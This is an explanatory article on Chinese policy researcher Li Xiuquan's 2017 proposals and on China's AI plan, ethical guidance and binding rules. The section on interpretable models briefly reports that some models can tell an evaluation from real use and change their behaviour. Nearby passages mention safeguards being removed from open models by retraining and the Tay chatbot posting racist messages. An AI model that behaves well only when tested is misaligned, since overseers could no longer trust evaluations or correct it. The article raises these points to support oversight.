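# Li Xiuquan on China's AI governance principles and ethical norms

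## Who is Li Xiuquan, and what kinds of document govern AI in China?

Li Xiuquan (李修全) is a Chinese policy researcher who has written on the safety, privacy and ethical problems of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 Li worked at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a policy research institute of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Between 2017 and 2026, the Chinese authorities issued a national AI plan, two sets of ethical guidance and several enforceable regulations. Li's confirmed writing on the subject dates from the very start of that period, so it is good evidence of what a researcher close to the ministry wanted before the rules existed, but much weaker evidence of Li's views on the rules.

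Official Chinese documents on AI vary in how binding they are. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans, including spending programmes, that set goals for ministries and provinces. Expert committees publish principles that companies should follow but that carry no penalties of their own. Agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, make rules that they can enforce against companies and people.

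### Li's post and published work

What is known of Li comes from a two-page article in *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), a Chinese journal. Li's (2017) *人工智能应用中的安全、隐私和伦理挑战及应对思考* (roughly, "Safety, privacy and ethical challenges in applying AI, and thoughts on a response") surveys the risks of AI and gives six recommendations for dealing with them. It ran in the journal's column for science and technology advice. Li was the sole author and signed as an associate research fellow (副研究员), the grade below full research fellow.

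The academy's Chinese name, 中国科学技术发展战略研究院, translates more literally as the Chinese institute for science and technology development strategy, which is a fair description of its field. It advises on policy and has no regulatory power.

According to Li's acknowledgements, two Ministry of Science and Technology grants paid for the research. One was for a study of how major national science projects and engineering programmes take shape. The other was titled "Drafting of the China AI 2.0 Plan" (中国人工智能2.0规划编制), and its number begins with 2016, the year before the State Council issued its national AI plan. So Li was doing ministry-funded work on AI planning at about the time the government was preparing its strategy. The grant does not show which passages of the national plan Li worked on, if any, or whether the "2.0" plan and the published one were the same project.

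This article is the only text by Li on AI policy with a confirmed title and year, but Li has almost certainly written more. A researcher in this position could be expected to write for policy journals such as *Forum on Science and Technology in China* (中国科技论坛) or newspapers such as *Guangming Daily* (光明日报), and later commentary may well exist there. Li also has no confirmed post after 2017, either at the academy or at the ministry's research centre for new-generation AI.

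Li was writing in 2017 and could not have been commenting on the 2019 principles, the 2021 norms or the regulations that followed. A match between Li's proposals and a later official text is evidence that Chinese policy researchers were already discussing the idea, but not that Li helped to write the text or approves of it.

### The State Council's 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划), dated 8 July 2017, is primarily an industrial strategy. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. It conceded that China trailed the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and top talent. It aimed for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, for some of it to lead by 2025, and for China to lead overall and be a major world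 centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the core AI industry were more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

The State Council set a timetable for rules alongside its industrial targets. By 2020 it wanted the first ethical norms, policies and regulations, but only in some fields. By 2025 it wanted the beginnings of a general system of laws, norms and policies, along with the ability to assess and control the safety of AI. By 2030 it wanted a more complete version of that system. The State Council was therefore explicit from the start that development would go ahead at full speed and rules would follow, field by field.

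Most of the plan's provisions on governance are in a chapter on supporting measures. The State Council called for research into civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system of traceability and accountability. It also wanted to settle who or what counts as the legal subject when an AI system acts, and what rights and duties follow. It planned early safety regulations for self-driving vehicles and service robots, since those applications were already fairly mature, and a code of conduct for designers of AI products. It identified employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

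For supervision, the published plan proposed a two-layer structure that would hold designers accountable and monitor applications, so that oversight would cover the whole process from algorithm design to use. Li's article similarly recommended an "open and transparent" (公开透明) national regulatory system covering the whole process from algorithm design and product development to application, with tougher punishment for violations and more self-discipline in the industry. Several of the Chinese phrases are the same. Li may have taken the wording from the plan, although it is not among the article's five references, or both texts may draw on the same preparatory work, which the "AI 2.0" grant makes quite possible. I take the overlap as evidence only that the article fit well within official thinking.

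The plan also commits the Chinese state to using AI heavily itself, including in courts, city management, policing and counter-terrorism. The State Council described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, partly because it could help the authorities grasp changes in group psychology promptly. The government that regulates AI in China thus also promotes and buys it, which is important context for the sections on privacy and ethics.

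The State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments, ministries and its own agencies. It requires officials to turn its goals into programmes, budgets and eventually regulations. A company that ignores the plan breaks no law, though it may miss out on money.

Research funding extends the plan to laboratories and companies that have no legal duty to follow it. In 2020 the Ministry of Science and Technology opened a funding round to carry out the plan. Its call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, allocated about 560 million yuan of state funds to 22 research tasks. Applicants working on general-purpose AI technologies or on economic and social applications had to find at least two yuan of matching funds for each yuan from the state. For sensing and chips, the ratio was one to one.

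### The governance committee and its guidance

The ethical guidance came from a different body, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the governance committee). On 17 June 2019 it published the Governance Principles, a set of eight principles for "responsible AI". On 25 September 2021 it published the more detailed Ethical Norms, which put the principles into effect.

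Xue Lan (薛澜), a scholar of public policy and science policy, chairs the committee. Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, in its profile *薛澜*, also lists Xue as dean of the college and a counsellor to the State Council. Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught in the United States and returned to Tsinghua in 1996. The AI researcher Yi Zeng has been a member since 2019, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which places the committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Both are involved in international discussions of AI ethics, and Zeng has served on the United Nations advisory body on AI and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

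Li has no documented role on the committee. Some contact is plausible because the academy and the committee are both linked to the ministry, but the Governance Principles do not show whether there was any. They end with the committee's name and the date, and no individual signed them (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence [国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会], 2019).

The governance committee is easily confused with China's New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee because Xue's name is associated with both. The advisory committee is a separate body that first met on 15 November 2017, well before the Governance Principles appeared. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, includes Xue alongside industry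 figures such as Min Wanli and Wang Haifeng. Min told a Chinese newspaper that the advisory committee's job was to give the government strategic guidance on AI, especially on developing the industry. The governance committee alone produced the ethical documents.

This kind of guidance is not binding. The committee wrote the Governance Principles in terms of what developers, users and others "should" do, and attached no penalties. A company that disregards them commits an offence only if it also breaks a law, such as one on privacy or product safety.

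Companies can adopt the guidance voluntarily, and some reportedly have. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) reports that, a year after the principles were published, Xue told a Chinese financial news service that more AI companies had released internal management policies based on them. Xue added that firms needed to be more active in strengthening their norms, above all on user privacy. Xue chairs the body that wrote the principles, so the criticism is probably more informative than the praise. A company can easily write an internal policy without changing how its products handle people's data.

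### Binding rules

A binding rule is a law or agency regulation that the authorities can enforce. The best-known binding rule on AI is the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to generative AI services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the agency most often involved in these rules, because so much of what AI companies sell reaches people through the internet.

"Interim" (暂行) or "trial" (试行) in a title means that the issuing body expects to revise the text after some experience with it, not that compliance is optional. The Ethical Norms are not enforceable, though their title sounds like that of an enforceable code. Who signed a document is usually a better guide to whether it is binding than its title, because an expert committee can only recommend, while an agency with legal powers can order and punish.

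Chinese scholars make much the same distinction. Liu and Yang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* (on the structure of China's AI governance policy and how to improve it), sorted policy texts from 2017 to 2024 into four groups: plans and opinions, laws and regulations, standards, and principles and initiatives. They then analysed the texts' content and found that "hard law", meaning rules with legal force, dominated, while softer constraints were too weak. The texts also focused disproportionately on the early stages of AI development over the middle and later ones. Liu and Yang recommend keeping hard law as the baseline and strengthening soft law alongside it.

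That is a useful corrective for anyone who knows Chinese AI governance mainly through its published principles, but I would treat it with a little caution. Liu and Yang studied texts on data, algorithms and computing power, and a sample that includes data protection will tend to lean towards hard law. A study of texts also cannot establish how often anyone enforces them. Still, their broad point that ethical guidance was secondary to hard law by 2024 fits the way the documents accumulated.

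### The documents in order

The State Council returned to general AI policy in August 2025 with its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), a news item in *Science & Technology Review*, the journal that carried Li's article, gives the date. "Opinions" here are government policy, similar to a plan. A set of ethics review measures for AI research and development is the other recent addition. Binding agency rules on recommendation algorithms took effect between the Ethical Norms and the Interim Measures.

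| Date | Document | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council plan |
| 2017, issue 15 | Li's article in *Science & Technology Review* | A researcher's own advice |
| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles | Non-binding guidance from the governance committee |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethical Norms | Non-binding guidance from the governance committee |
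| 2023 | Interim Measures | Binding rule |
| 2025 | Ethics review measures, draft | Draft, not yet in force |
| 26 August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | State Council policy |
| April 2026 | Ethics review measures, final form | Trial rule |

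## What did Li propose in 2017, before China had AI governance principles?

In the 2017 article, Li expected robots and programs to assist people with repetitive and dangerous work, and grouped the resulting problems under safety, privacy and ethics. The article has no data and few examples, and some of its arguments are one sentence long.

Li's article came out just after the State Council released its national plan on 20 July 2017. The same issue's page of quotations includes remarks dated as late as 31 July, so readers could already compare the two texts, though Li may have finished writing before the plan's release. The ministry grant for the "AI 2.0" plan does not make Li an author of the national plan. According to a briefing transcript from the State Council's press office, 国务院新闻办 (2017), the vice-minister of science and technology Li Meng (李萌, a different person) said that several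 hundred experts had helped research and prepare the national plan.

### Safety, including superintelligence

On safety, Li first discussed misuse. Hackers could build attack software that learns, imitates a system's real users, and changes its methods to stay in the system as long as possible. They could also use AI to steal private information. Li added that people could use AI to steer public opinion by tailoring what each person reads online, but did not develop the point.

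Harm can also occur without a criminal. Li blamed immature technology, including deep learning (the method behind most modern AI, which uses many-layered networks), whose models are hard for people to interpret. Poor design or manufacture could make a robot malfunction. Weak security could then let someone exploit a defect. For example, an intruder who takes over a driverless car can make it hurt people.

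Li treated superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, as a distant and uncertain risk. Such a system might improve itself, develop something like human self-awareness and threaten human dominance or even survival. Li listed Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil among those who worry about this. Kurzweil is an odd inclusion because he is famous for looking forward to the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Li wrote that nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive, but that people should consider the danger in advance because it could appear suddenly if the breakthrough comes before they are ready.

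Opinion in China varied at the time. 国务院新闻办 recorded Li Meng saying at the July briefing that international opinion generally expected even "strong" AI, close to human intelligence, to arrive only around 2050. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), a news item in the previous issue of Li Xiuquan's journal, covered the polarised debate over whether AI threatens humanity. It reported the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that the greatest threats were to the balance of the world economy and of global power.

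Li's case for preparing early requires only a real chance of severe harm and precautions that take time to put in place, not a predicted date for superintelligence. The mention of self-awareness weakens the case slightly, because a machine could be dangerous and hard to control without being conscious. The bigger weakness is that none of Li's six proposals deals specifically with superintelligence.

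### Privacy

Li saw privacy risks when companies collect data, store it and draw conclusions from it. Devices in the home can identify people by fingerprint or heartbeat, adjust the lights and music to their habits, and assess their health from sleep, exercise and diet. Such a system may reveal more about people than they know about themselves, and a company could illegally exploit the information for profit. Because AI needs so much computing power, developers often build it on cloud services, where attackers can reach the stored data.

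Li also described the risk from inference. Software can combine browsing records, chats, purchases and other fragments into an account of someone's movements, preferences and habits, and then predict what that person will want to buy. Each fragment may be harmless by itself, so a privacy rule that covers only the collection of sensitive data would miss much of the problem. Li did not draw this conclusion and said only that privacy rules should develop alongside the technology.

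Li wrote about privacy mostly as a matter between consumers and businesses. In this part of the article, Li mentioned governments only as customers of cloud storage, which is a large omission given how heavily the national plan relied on AI for policing and social management.

### Ethics: what machines should do and who answers for them

Li considered ethics the most distinctive problem that AI poses. Li's example was a driverless car that cannot stop in time for three pedestrians ahead and must either hit them or swerve into one person at the roadside. Li did not say which the car should do, but used the example to show that AI turns ethical questions into rules inside a system. Li also warned that designers who ignore social ethics may produce machines that follow a different logic from people's, with serious consequences.

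Li is right about the timing, since a manufacturer has to decide in advance what a human driver would decide in a moment of panic. But people disagree about whether the car should swerve, which Li did not address. Designers who are told to follow society's moral rules therefore still don't know what to build.

Li then asked what machines should have the authority to decide. Researchers were already exploring AI for analysing court cases, diagnosing disease and planning against an opponent in command settings. Li wrote that even if a machine makes better decisions than a person, people still have to ask whether it is entitled to make them. Li added that people may come to depend on machines in more and more fields before they have settled that question. Li left this question open as well.

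To illustrate what machines learn from their users, Li cited a report by the state news agency Xinhua that a foreign chatbot had learned to swear and make racist remarks within 24 hours of going online. Li did not name the chatbot, but the details match Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay posted racist and sexist messages in response to users' questions and denied the Holocaust (Ingram, 2016). Li concluded that a robot's users should bear moral and perhaps even legal responsibility for it, much as a guardian does.

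The comparison suits a household robot better than it suits Tay. A guardian has a good deal of control over one child, but none of the many strangers who talked to Tay controlled it. Microsoft chose to let the chatbot learn from the public and, according to Ingram, set about fixing it. The company is the more natural party to hold responsible for a public service like this.

### Interpretable models

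Li's first proposal was to make explainable and predictable AI a priority of basic research. Li argued that when a machine-learning system goes wrong, people struggle to explain why, and that even its developers cannot accurately predict the limits of its behaviour.

The argument is stronger for explaining failures than for predicting them. An investigator who must decide whether a car's designer, manufacturer or owner caused a crash needs to know why the car turned. Prediction depends less on understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did, and developers can likewise learn a good deal about an opaque model by testing it. Transparency also does not guarantee predictability, since a program with simple, public rules can still surprise its designers in a complicated environment.

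But tests of AI also have a weakness, which helps Li's case. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model may behave well only because it is being tested, developers have good reason to look inside it too.

Li had hoped that researchers would design more transparent models. By 2026 they had made some progress in examining finished models instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced computation in a language model through its individual neurons. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the internal activity of the company's model Claude as difficult to understand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that even developers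 often have trouble predicting how models will behave.

### Legislation, ethical codes and certification

Li's second proposal was for China to legislate on who counts as the legal subject in important applications of AI, and what rights, duties and liabilities follow. Li noted that the European Union and Japan had begun to explore laws on robots, and cited a May 2016 draft report from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee.

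The European draft's controversial answer was to propose the status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, as noted in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (2021), a Chinese study of the need for ethical regulation of AI. Li took no position on this idea. The remark about guardians suggests, though only weakly, that Li expected people to be responsible for their machines.

Li's third proposal was an ethical code for research and development. It would guide designers and manufacturers in assessing a robot's moral risks, so that they build in society's rules from the start. Of Li's proposals, this one is closest to the guidance that the governance committee later published. The difficulty with the driverless car also applies here, because Li did not say who should choose between competing moral rules.

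Fourth, Li recommended higher safety standards and certification. A reliable product should work in varied conditions and withstand deliberate attacks, and confirming this independently would require strict testing. Li expected certification to win public trust and so protect the industry's healthy growth. The State Council's national plan had similar aims. It calls for AI testing platforms and security certification, and lists interpretability among the issues that evaluators should examine, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

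### Supervision after release

Li's fifth proposal was supervision of the whole process. Li reasoned that intelligent systems keep learning and exploring in use, so developers and certifiers cannot remove every risk beforehand and the state has to keep supervising. Li included data collection among the stages to supervise, which the national plan did not. This fits the article's concern with privacy.

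Tay is a good example of the problem, because an inspector who tested the chatbot on the morning of its release would have done so before it learned from the people who corrupted it.

With most large language models, by contrast, the developer trains the model, fixes its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) and then releases it. Conversations with users do not alter those parameters, although the developer may train a later version on those conversations. Some products store notes about a user and feed them back to the model, so the product can change somewhat while the model stays the same. But between updates, the model on sale is the one the testers examined, so Li's stated reason mostly does not apply to the model itself. Certification is therefore more useful than Li's argument implies, provided that someone repeats it for each update.

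Li's conclusion still holds, but for other reasons. No tester can try every request or setting, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. New uses can also create new risks, even if the model learns nothing after testing. Suppose a company certifies a model as a writing assistant and a customer then connects it to a payment system. A mistake that once produced a bad paragraph can now send money to the wrong person.

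Fixes to a model may also be undone. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written with more than 100 contributors, warn that people can tamper with models whose parameters are available to download and remove their safeguards relatively easily. They recommend testing how well such models withstand deliberate retraining before release, and monitoring what happens afterwards. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on other computer systems, they want real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene while an agent is running.

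Li's case did not depend on continuous learning, since the article had already warned that hackers might take over a safe machine. The claim was also modest, because certification cannot remove every risk from cars or medicines either, and a government that knows this must still decide how closely to watch a given product. Li did not say which agency should monitor products or what powers it would need.

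### International cooperation, and what Li left out

Finally, Li proposed that countries govern AI together, with a clear division of work between scientists, governments and international organisations, joint research on the ethics and safety of robots, and common technical and safety standards. The State Council also favoured cooperation, but the DigiChina translation shows that it wanted Chinese companies to lead in writing standards and to use them to sell AI abroad. Li did not mention this competition, which is likely to make common standards harder to agree on.

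The article also omits employment, the national plan's main near-term concern. Li mentioned machines taking over human tasks, but only as a benefit. In the same issue, vice-minister Wang Zhigang put changes in employment first among the problems AI might bring.

Li's most striking omission is discrimination by algorithms. He discussed AI in the courts and asked whether a machine is entitled to judge, but not whether it would judge different groups of people equally well. A system can be secure and protect everyone's data but still treat some people unfairly. *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a later Chinese review of AI ethics, cites parole algorithms that may be biased by race or culture and lending algorithms that may wrongly refuse applicants. By then, Chinese guidance had begun to address the problem. Fairness is the second of the 2019 Governance Principles, and the first article of the 2021 Ethical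 Norms names bias and discrimination.

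## What do the 2019 principles and 2021 ethical norms ask for, and what has Li said of them?

The governance committee's two documents cover many of the same topics as Li's 2017 article and add fairness, which Li had left out. The 2019 Governance Principles set eight broad aims for everyone involved in AI. The 2021 Ethical Norms, which run to 25 articles, give particular groups their own duties. No comment by Li on either document has been found in Chinese or English, so only his 2017 article can be compared with them.

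### What "responsible AI" means

The office in charge of carrying out the State Council's 2017 plan set up the committee, whose main task for 2019 was to draft the Governance Principles. According to the committee's release notice, members collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and sought comments from various groups. The committee said the result reflected a broad consensus. The notice has no details of who responded or what they objected to, so outsiders cannot judge how much the consultation changed.

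The document's subtitle is "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence", but the committee never defined the phrase. Readers have to infer its meaning from the preamble and the principles, where the committee asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable and that serves human well-being, with developers and users accountable for what they do with it. "Responsible" therefore describes people at least as much as machines, and nothing in the text suggests that an AI system could itself be blamed for harm.

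The committee addressed the principles to all parties involved in developing AI. In the sixth principle it named developers, users and "beneficiaries", though the English version on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, has "relevant parties" instead of "beneficiaries". Government departments appear only in the seventh principle, in a list of bodies that should cooperate. The 2019 text is thus mostly about the people who make and use AI, and gives very little guidance to officials who regulate or buy it.

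### The eight principles

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has the full text in English. Under the first principle, harmony and friendliness, AI should serve human well-being, conform to human values and respect human rights. The third, inclusivity and sharing, includes environmental aims and help for poorer regions and disadvantaged people, and opposes monopolies over data and platforms. The fourth, respect for privacy, calls for limits on collecting and using personal data, and better ways to give and withdraw consent. The seventh, open collaboration, encourages cooperation between disciplines, institutions and countries, while respecting each country's own way of governing AI. The eighth, agile governance, calls for adjusting rules as the technology and its risks become clearer.

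In the second principle, fairness and justice, the committee called for equal opportunity and for the removal of bias at every stage from data acquisition to use. Covering every stage makes sense because a hiring program may learn bias from the records of a firm that rarely promoted women, and even a sound program can treat people unfairly if a manager uses it for jobs it wasn't designed to assess.

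DigiChina translates the aim as to "eliminate bias and discrimination", while the Institute of Automation's version adds "as much as possible". The softer wording is more realistic, but neither version defines bias. Suppose a bank's lending model approves city applicants more often than rural ones because city incomes are higher. The bank could keep one income threshold for everyone, or set different thresholds to bring the approval rates closer together. Reasonable people would disagree about which is fairer, and the bank couldn't use the principle to decide.

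The fifth principle is that AI should be 安全 and controllable. The Chinese word covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, so DigiChina translates it as "secure/safe". Systems should steadily become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and better at resisting tampering. They should also "gradually achieve" auditability and traceability, so that someone can inspect a system and trace a result to its source.

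The committee set no deadline and no minimum standard. A developer whose model is slightly less opaque than last year's has arguably complied, even if nobody can explain the model's mistakes. The gradual wording was sensible in 2019, since a strict demand for explanations would have ruled out much of deep learning, but it also makes it very hard to show that anyone has failed to comply.

Under the sixth principle, shared responsibility, developers and users should have a strong sense of social responsibility, discipline themselves, and obey laws and ethical standards. People should be told about an AI application's possible risks and effects. The committee also wanted an "accountability mechanism" to clarify who is responsible for what, but did not say who should create it or who should pay when an AI system injures someone. Li had asked for legislation on much the same question two years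 earlier.

### What the Ethical Norms add

The committee researched specific topics, drafted the Ethical Norms and took comments before publishing them. According to the ministry's release, the norms are meant to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI. They apply to individuals, companies and other organisations.

The committee set six basic requirements: improve human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. The first five mostly develop the 2019 principles. Ethical literacy is newer, and means people should learn about AI ethics and join the debate without underestimating or exaggerating the risks.

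In 2019 controllability was a quality of systems that engineers should improve. By 2021 the committee also described it as a set of rights that people have over AI: to decline an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system at any time. The first two rights are fairly easy to apply. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, label what it can and cannot do, and offer a simple way to opt out.

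The right to stop a system is harder to interpret, because a bank can't let any customer switch off its fraud detection. The committee gave this right to humans (人类) in general, so it probably meant that someone with proper authority must always be able to stop the system, but it did not say who.

The 18 specific requirements fall into four groups based on what people do with AI. Several groups can apply to the same organisation, such as a company that trains a model, sells access to it and uses it in its own offices.

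| Activity | What it includes | Specific requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | Planning, making policy and standards, allocating resources, supervision | Practise agile governance; set an example; use power properly; guard against risks; be inclusive and open |
| Research and development | Scientific research, technology and product development | Exercise self-discipline; improve data quality; make systems safer and more transparent; avoid bias |
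| Supply | Production, operation, sales | Respect market rules; control quality; protect users' rights; prepare for emergencies |
| Use | Procurement, consumption, operation | Use AI in good faith; avoid misuse; never use it for illegal or harmful ends; report problems; learn to use it competently |

In 2019, agile governance and open collaboration were principles for everyone. The 2021 norms made them duties of managers and made opposition to monopolies a duty of suppliers. The 2021 norms have no real equivalent to the 2019 passages on saving resources and narrowing the gaps between regions, only a general mention of sustainable development.

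The management section is the most significant addition because it applies largely to officials. Under Article 7, they should define the limits of their own powers, follow set procedures and respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity. They must not misuse power to harm anyone's lawful rights. These rules are notable coming from a state committee, given how much the Chinese government itself uses AI. But an expert committee cannot make the police or the courts comply.

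### Who answers for harm

The two documents differ most clearly on responsibility for harm. The Ethical Norms begin with a general rule that humans bear "ultimate" responsibility, so they should accept scrutiny and not evade their responsibilities. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that the machine made the decision. The rule does not single out any particular person, though, and the articles on specific groups do more to assign responsibility.

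Suppose a hospital buys software for reading chest scans, and the software misses a disease in older patients because the developer trained it mainly on scans of younger ones. Under the 2021 norms, the developer should have carried out an ethics review when collecting the data and looked for this kind of bias (Article 13). It should also have been working to make the system traceable (Article 12), so that investigators could find the cause.

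The supplier, which may be the same company, should have monitored the product's quality and prevented injuries from defects in its design (Article 15). It should also have an emergency procedure and a plan for compensating losses, respond promptly to user feedback, and be ready to help others intervene in the system lawfully (Article 17).

The hospital counts as a user, so it should have assessed the software before using it and understood its limits (Articles 18 and 19). Once its doctors noticed the missed cases, it should have reported them and helped fix the problem (Article 21). Officials should have been monitoring the risks and running a warning system (Article 8).

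These articles are much more useful than the 2019 wording, and a hospital manager could turn them into a decent checklist for buying software. However, they do not settle who pays. In a case like this, everyone may have failed a little, and the committee gave no rule for dividing the loss. Under Article 17, suppliers should prepare for compensation, but the article sets no amount. Because the norms are non-binding guidance, an injured patient would have to rely on ordinary law.

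### Compared with Li's proposal

The research and development section of the norms is close to the ethical code that Li had proposed. Under Article 10, developers should bring ethics into every stage of their work, review that work themselves, and refuse projects that violate ethical standards.

Some of the vocabulary also matches Li's earlier call for AI that is explainable, understandable and predictable. The 2019 principle on safety mentions only explainability, while Article 12 of the Ethical Norms includes all three. These were common ideas in AI ethics by 2021, however.

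The committee covered far more people than Li's code would have, including suppliers, users and officials. It asked users to understand a product's limits and avoid harming others, whereas Li had treated them as guardians. It gave suppliers the heavier work of monitoring, emergency response and compensation. This division of responsibility suits a public chatbot like Tay better than Li's does.

The committee told developers to review their own work but did not give them the guidance on assessing moral risks that Li had wanted in the code. It also set no threshold at which a project becomes unacceptable.

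The committee also did not resolve the difficulty with Li's driverless car. It told everyone to follow both the common values of humanity and the ethics of their country or region, but these can conflict, and the norms do not rank them. The committee did say that the public interest comes first, but a designer choosing between three pedestrians and one would still have to decide what the public interest requires.

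### Do the documents have any force?

An obvious objection to the norms is that anyone can ignore them. The introductory note to CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), correctly states that the document doesn't specify how the norms will be enforced or mention any punishment for violating them. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, repeats this almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. The committee made itself responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation, but it set up no inspections or complaints procedure. Vague wording adds to the problem, because even a company willing to comply may not know what counts as enough transparency or too much bias.

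MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, makes a broader criticism in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, which advises European policymakers to treat the Chinese government's rhetoric on AI ethics with great caution. MERICS accepts that there is genuine concern for ethics in China but says it coexists with the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. If MERICS is right, adding fines would not be enough, since the authorities could punish companies for misusing data while continuing to use AI in these ways themselves.

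Defenders reply that the documents were meant to precede more detailed rules. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, a report in the state-run *China Daily*, described the Governance Principles as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. In *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, on AI governance and the modernisation of the Chinese state, Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng (2023) argue more generally that changes in shared ideas about governance guide the creation of new institutions and abilities, which then help to develop the ideas further.

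In *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (2021), a paper on the ethical problems of AI and how to respond to them, Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu want ethical norms to work together with education reform, technical tools, law and international cooperation. This is a more modest defence, because they accept that norms are not enough by themselves. The committee seems to have agreed, since in Article 24 it invited government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms of their own.

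Some later texts support the defenders. In 2019 the committee said only that AI systems should gradually become traceable. The 2025 draft of the ethics review measures, quoted in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), an article in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*, is much more definite. It would require developers to keep logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, so that when something goes wrong an investigator can find the stage that failed and the person responsible. The draft's review criteria also include fairness and controllability. The authorities issued the measures in April 2026, and a month later a national standards committee released a technical guideline on AI ethics and safety, as Jiang and Shi (2026) reported in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*.

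This fits the claim that broad aims came first and details followed, though it does not prove that the later drafters took their ideas from the Governance Principles. The claim is more convincing for companies and laboratories than for the state. As quoted in the Shanghai article, the draft makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions, companies and similar bodies responsible for managing the ethics of their own AI work. The list is open-ended, but it does not name the police, the courts or any ministry, the bodies whose power Article 7 of the Ethical Norms would restrain.

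## What is agile governance, and how do the principles relate to later binding rules?

Agile governance means adjusting the rules for a technology as its risks become clearer, instead of waiting until a complete law is possible. The governance committee made it the eighth of the 2019 Governance Principles. Chinese agencies have since issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. They heavily revised the generative AI rule before it took effect, so it is a useful test of whether regulators practice agile governance.

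### The wording of the eighth principle

In DigiChina's English translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), the committee calls for respecting the "natural laws" of AI development, and for finding and resolving risks while still promoting innovation. It also wants better management methods and governance over the whole life of a product. The Chinese text says risks should be found promptly (及时), but the translation omits this word, the only one in the agile governance principle that suggests speed.

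The committee did not say who should change a rule or how often anyone should review it. Regulators could cite the principle either to loosen a rule or to tighten it. The 2021 Ethical Norms give slightly more guidance. In Article 5, the committee told managers to recognise AI's limits as well as its potential, stay realistic and avoid chasing quick results. Agile governance is therefore supposed to be responsive, which sometimes means going slowly.

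The committee ended the principle by calling for continued research into the potential risks of "increasingly advanced AI" and for people to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. This is the closest the principles come to Li's worry about superintelligence, and the committee shared Li's view that people should study the danger before it arrives. But it did not define "advanced" or set a level of capability at which a developer should stop.

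That last sentence matters because adjusting rules in light of experience only works if society can recover from what goes wrong. Regulators can tighten the rules after a chatbot gives bad advice, but that would be too late for a system whose first serious failure is irreversible. The committee seems to have recognized this, since it asked for forecasting as well as correction, but it didn't say what officials should do if the forecast is bad.

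### Xue Lan on slow rules and fast technology

Xue Lan, the committee's chair, explained the thinking in *Agile Governance*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Kaiser Kuo. Kuo asked about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules for it. Xue thought AI was an extreme case, because new frontier models come out every few months or even weeks and he could not think of an area that AI would not affect.

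Xue said that a careful regulator normally reviews all the evidence, consults experts and the affected parties, and tries to leave no gaps, but the technology has changed by the time the regulator finishes. Xue concluded that regulators have to move sooner and accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and that they should stop treating companies as opponents. Kuo's outline of the conversation also includes light-touch tools as an element of agile governance.

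Xue had given a different reason for agile governance two years earlier, at the China Development Forum. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), Xue described a "joint ignorance" (共同无知) in which companies don't know what most concerns the government and the government doesn't know what risks the technology may bring. This is arguably a better case for agile governance than speed, because if neither side understands the risks, a comprehensive law would be largely guesswork, however quickly it passed.

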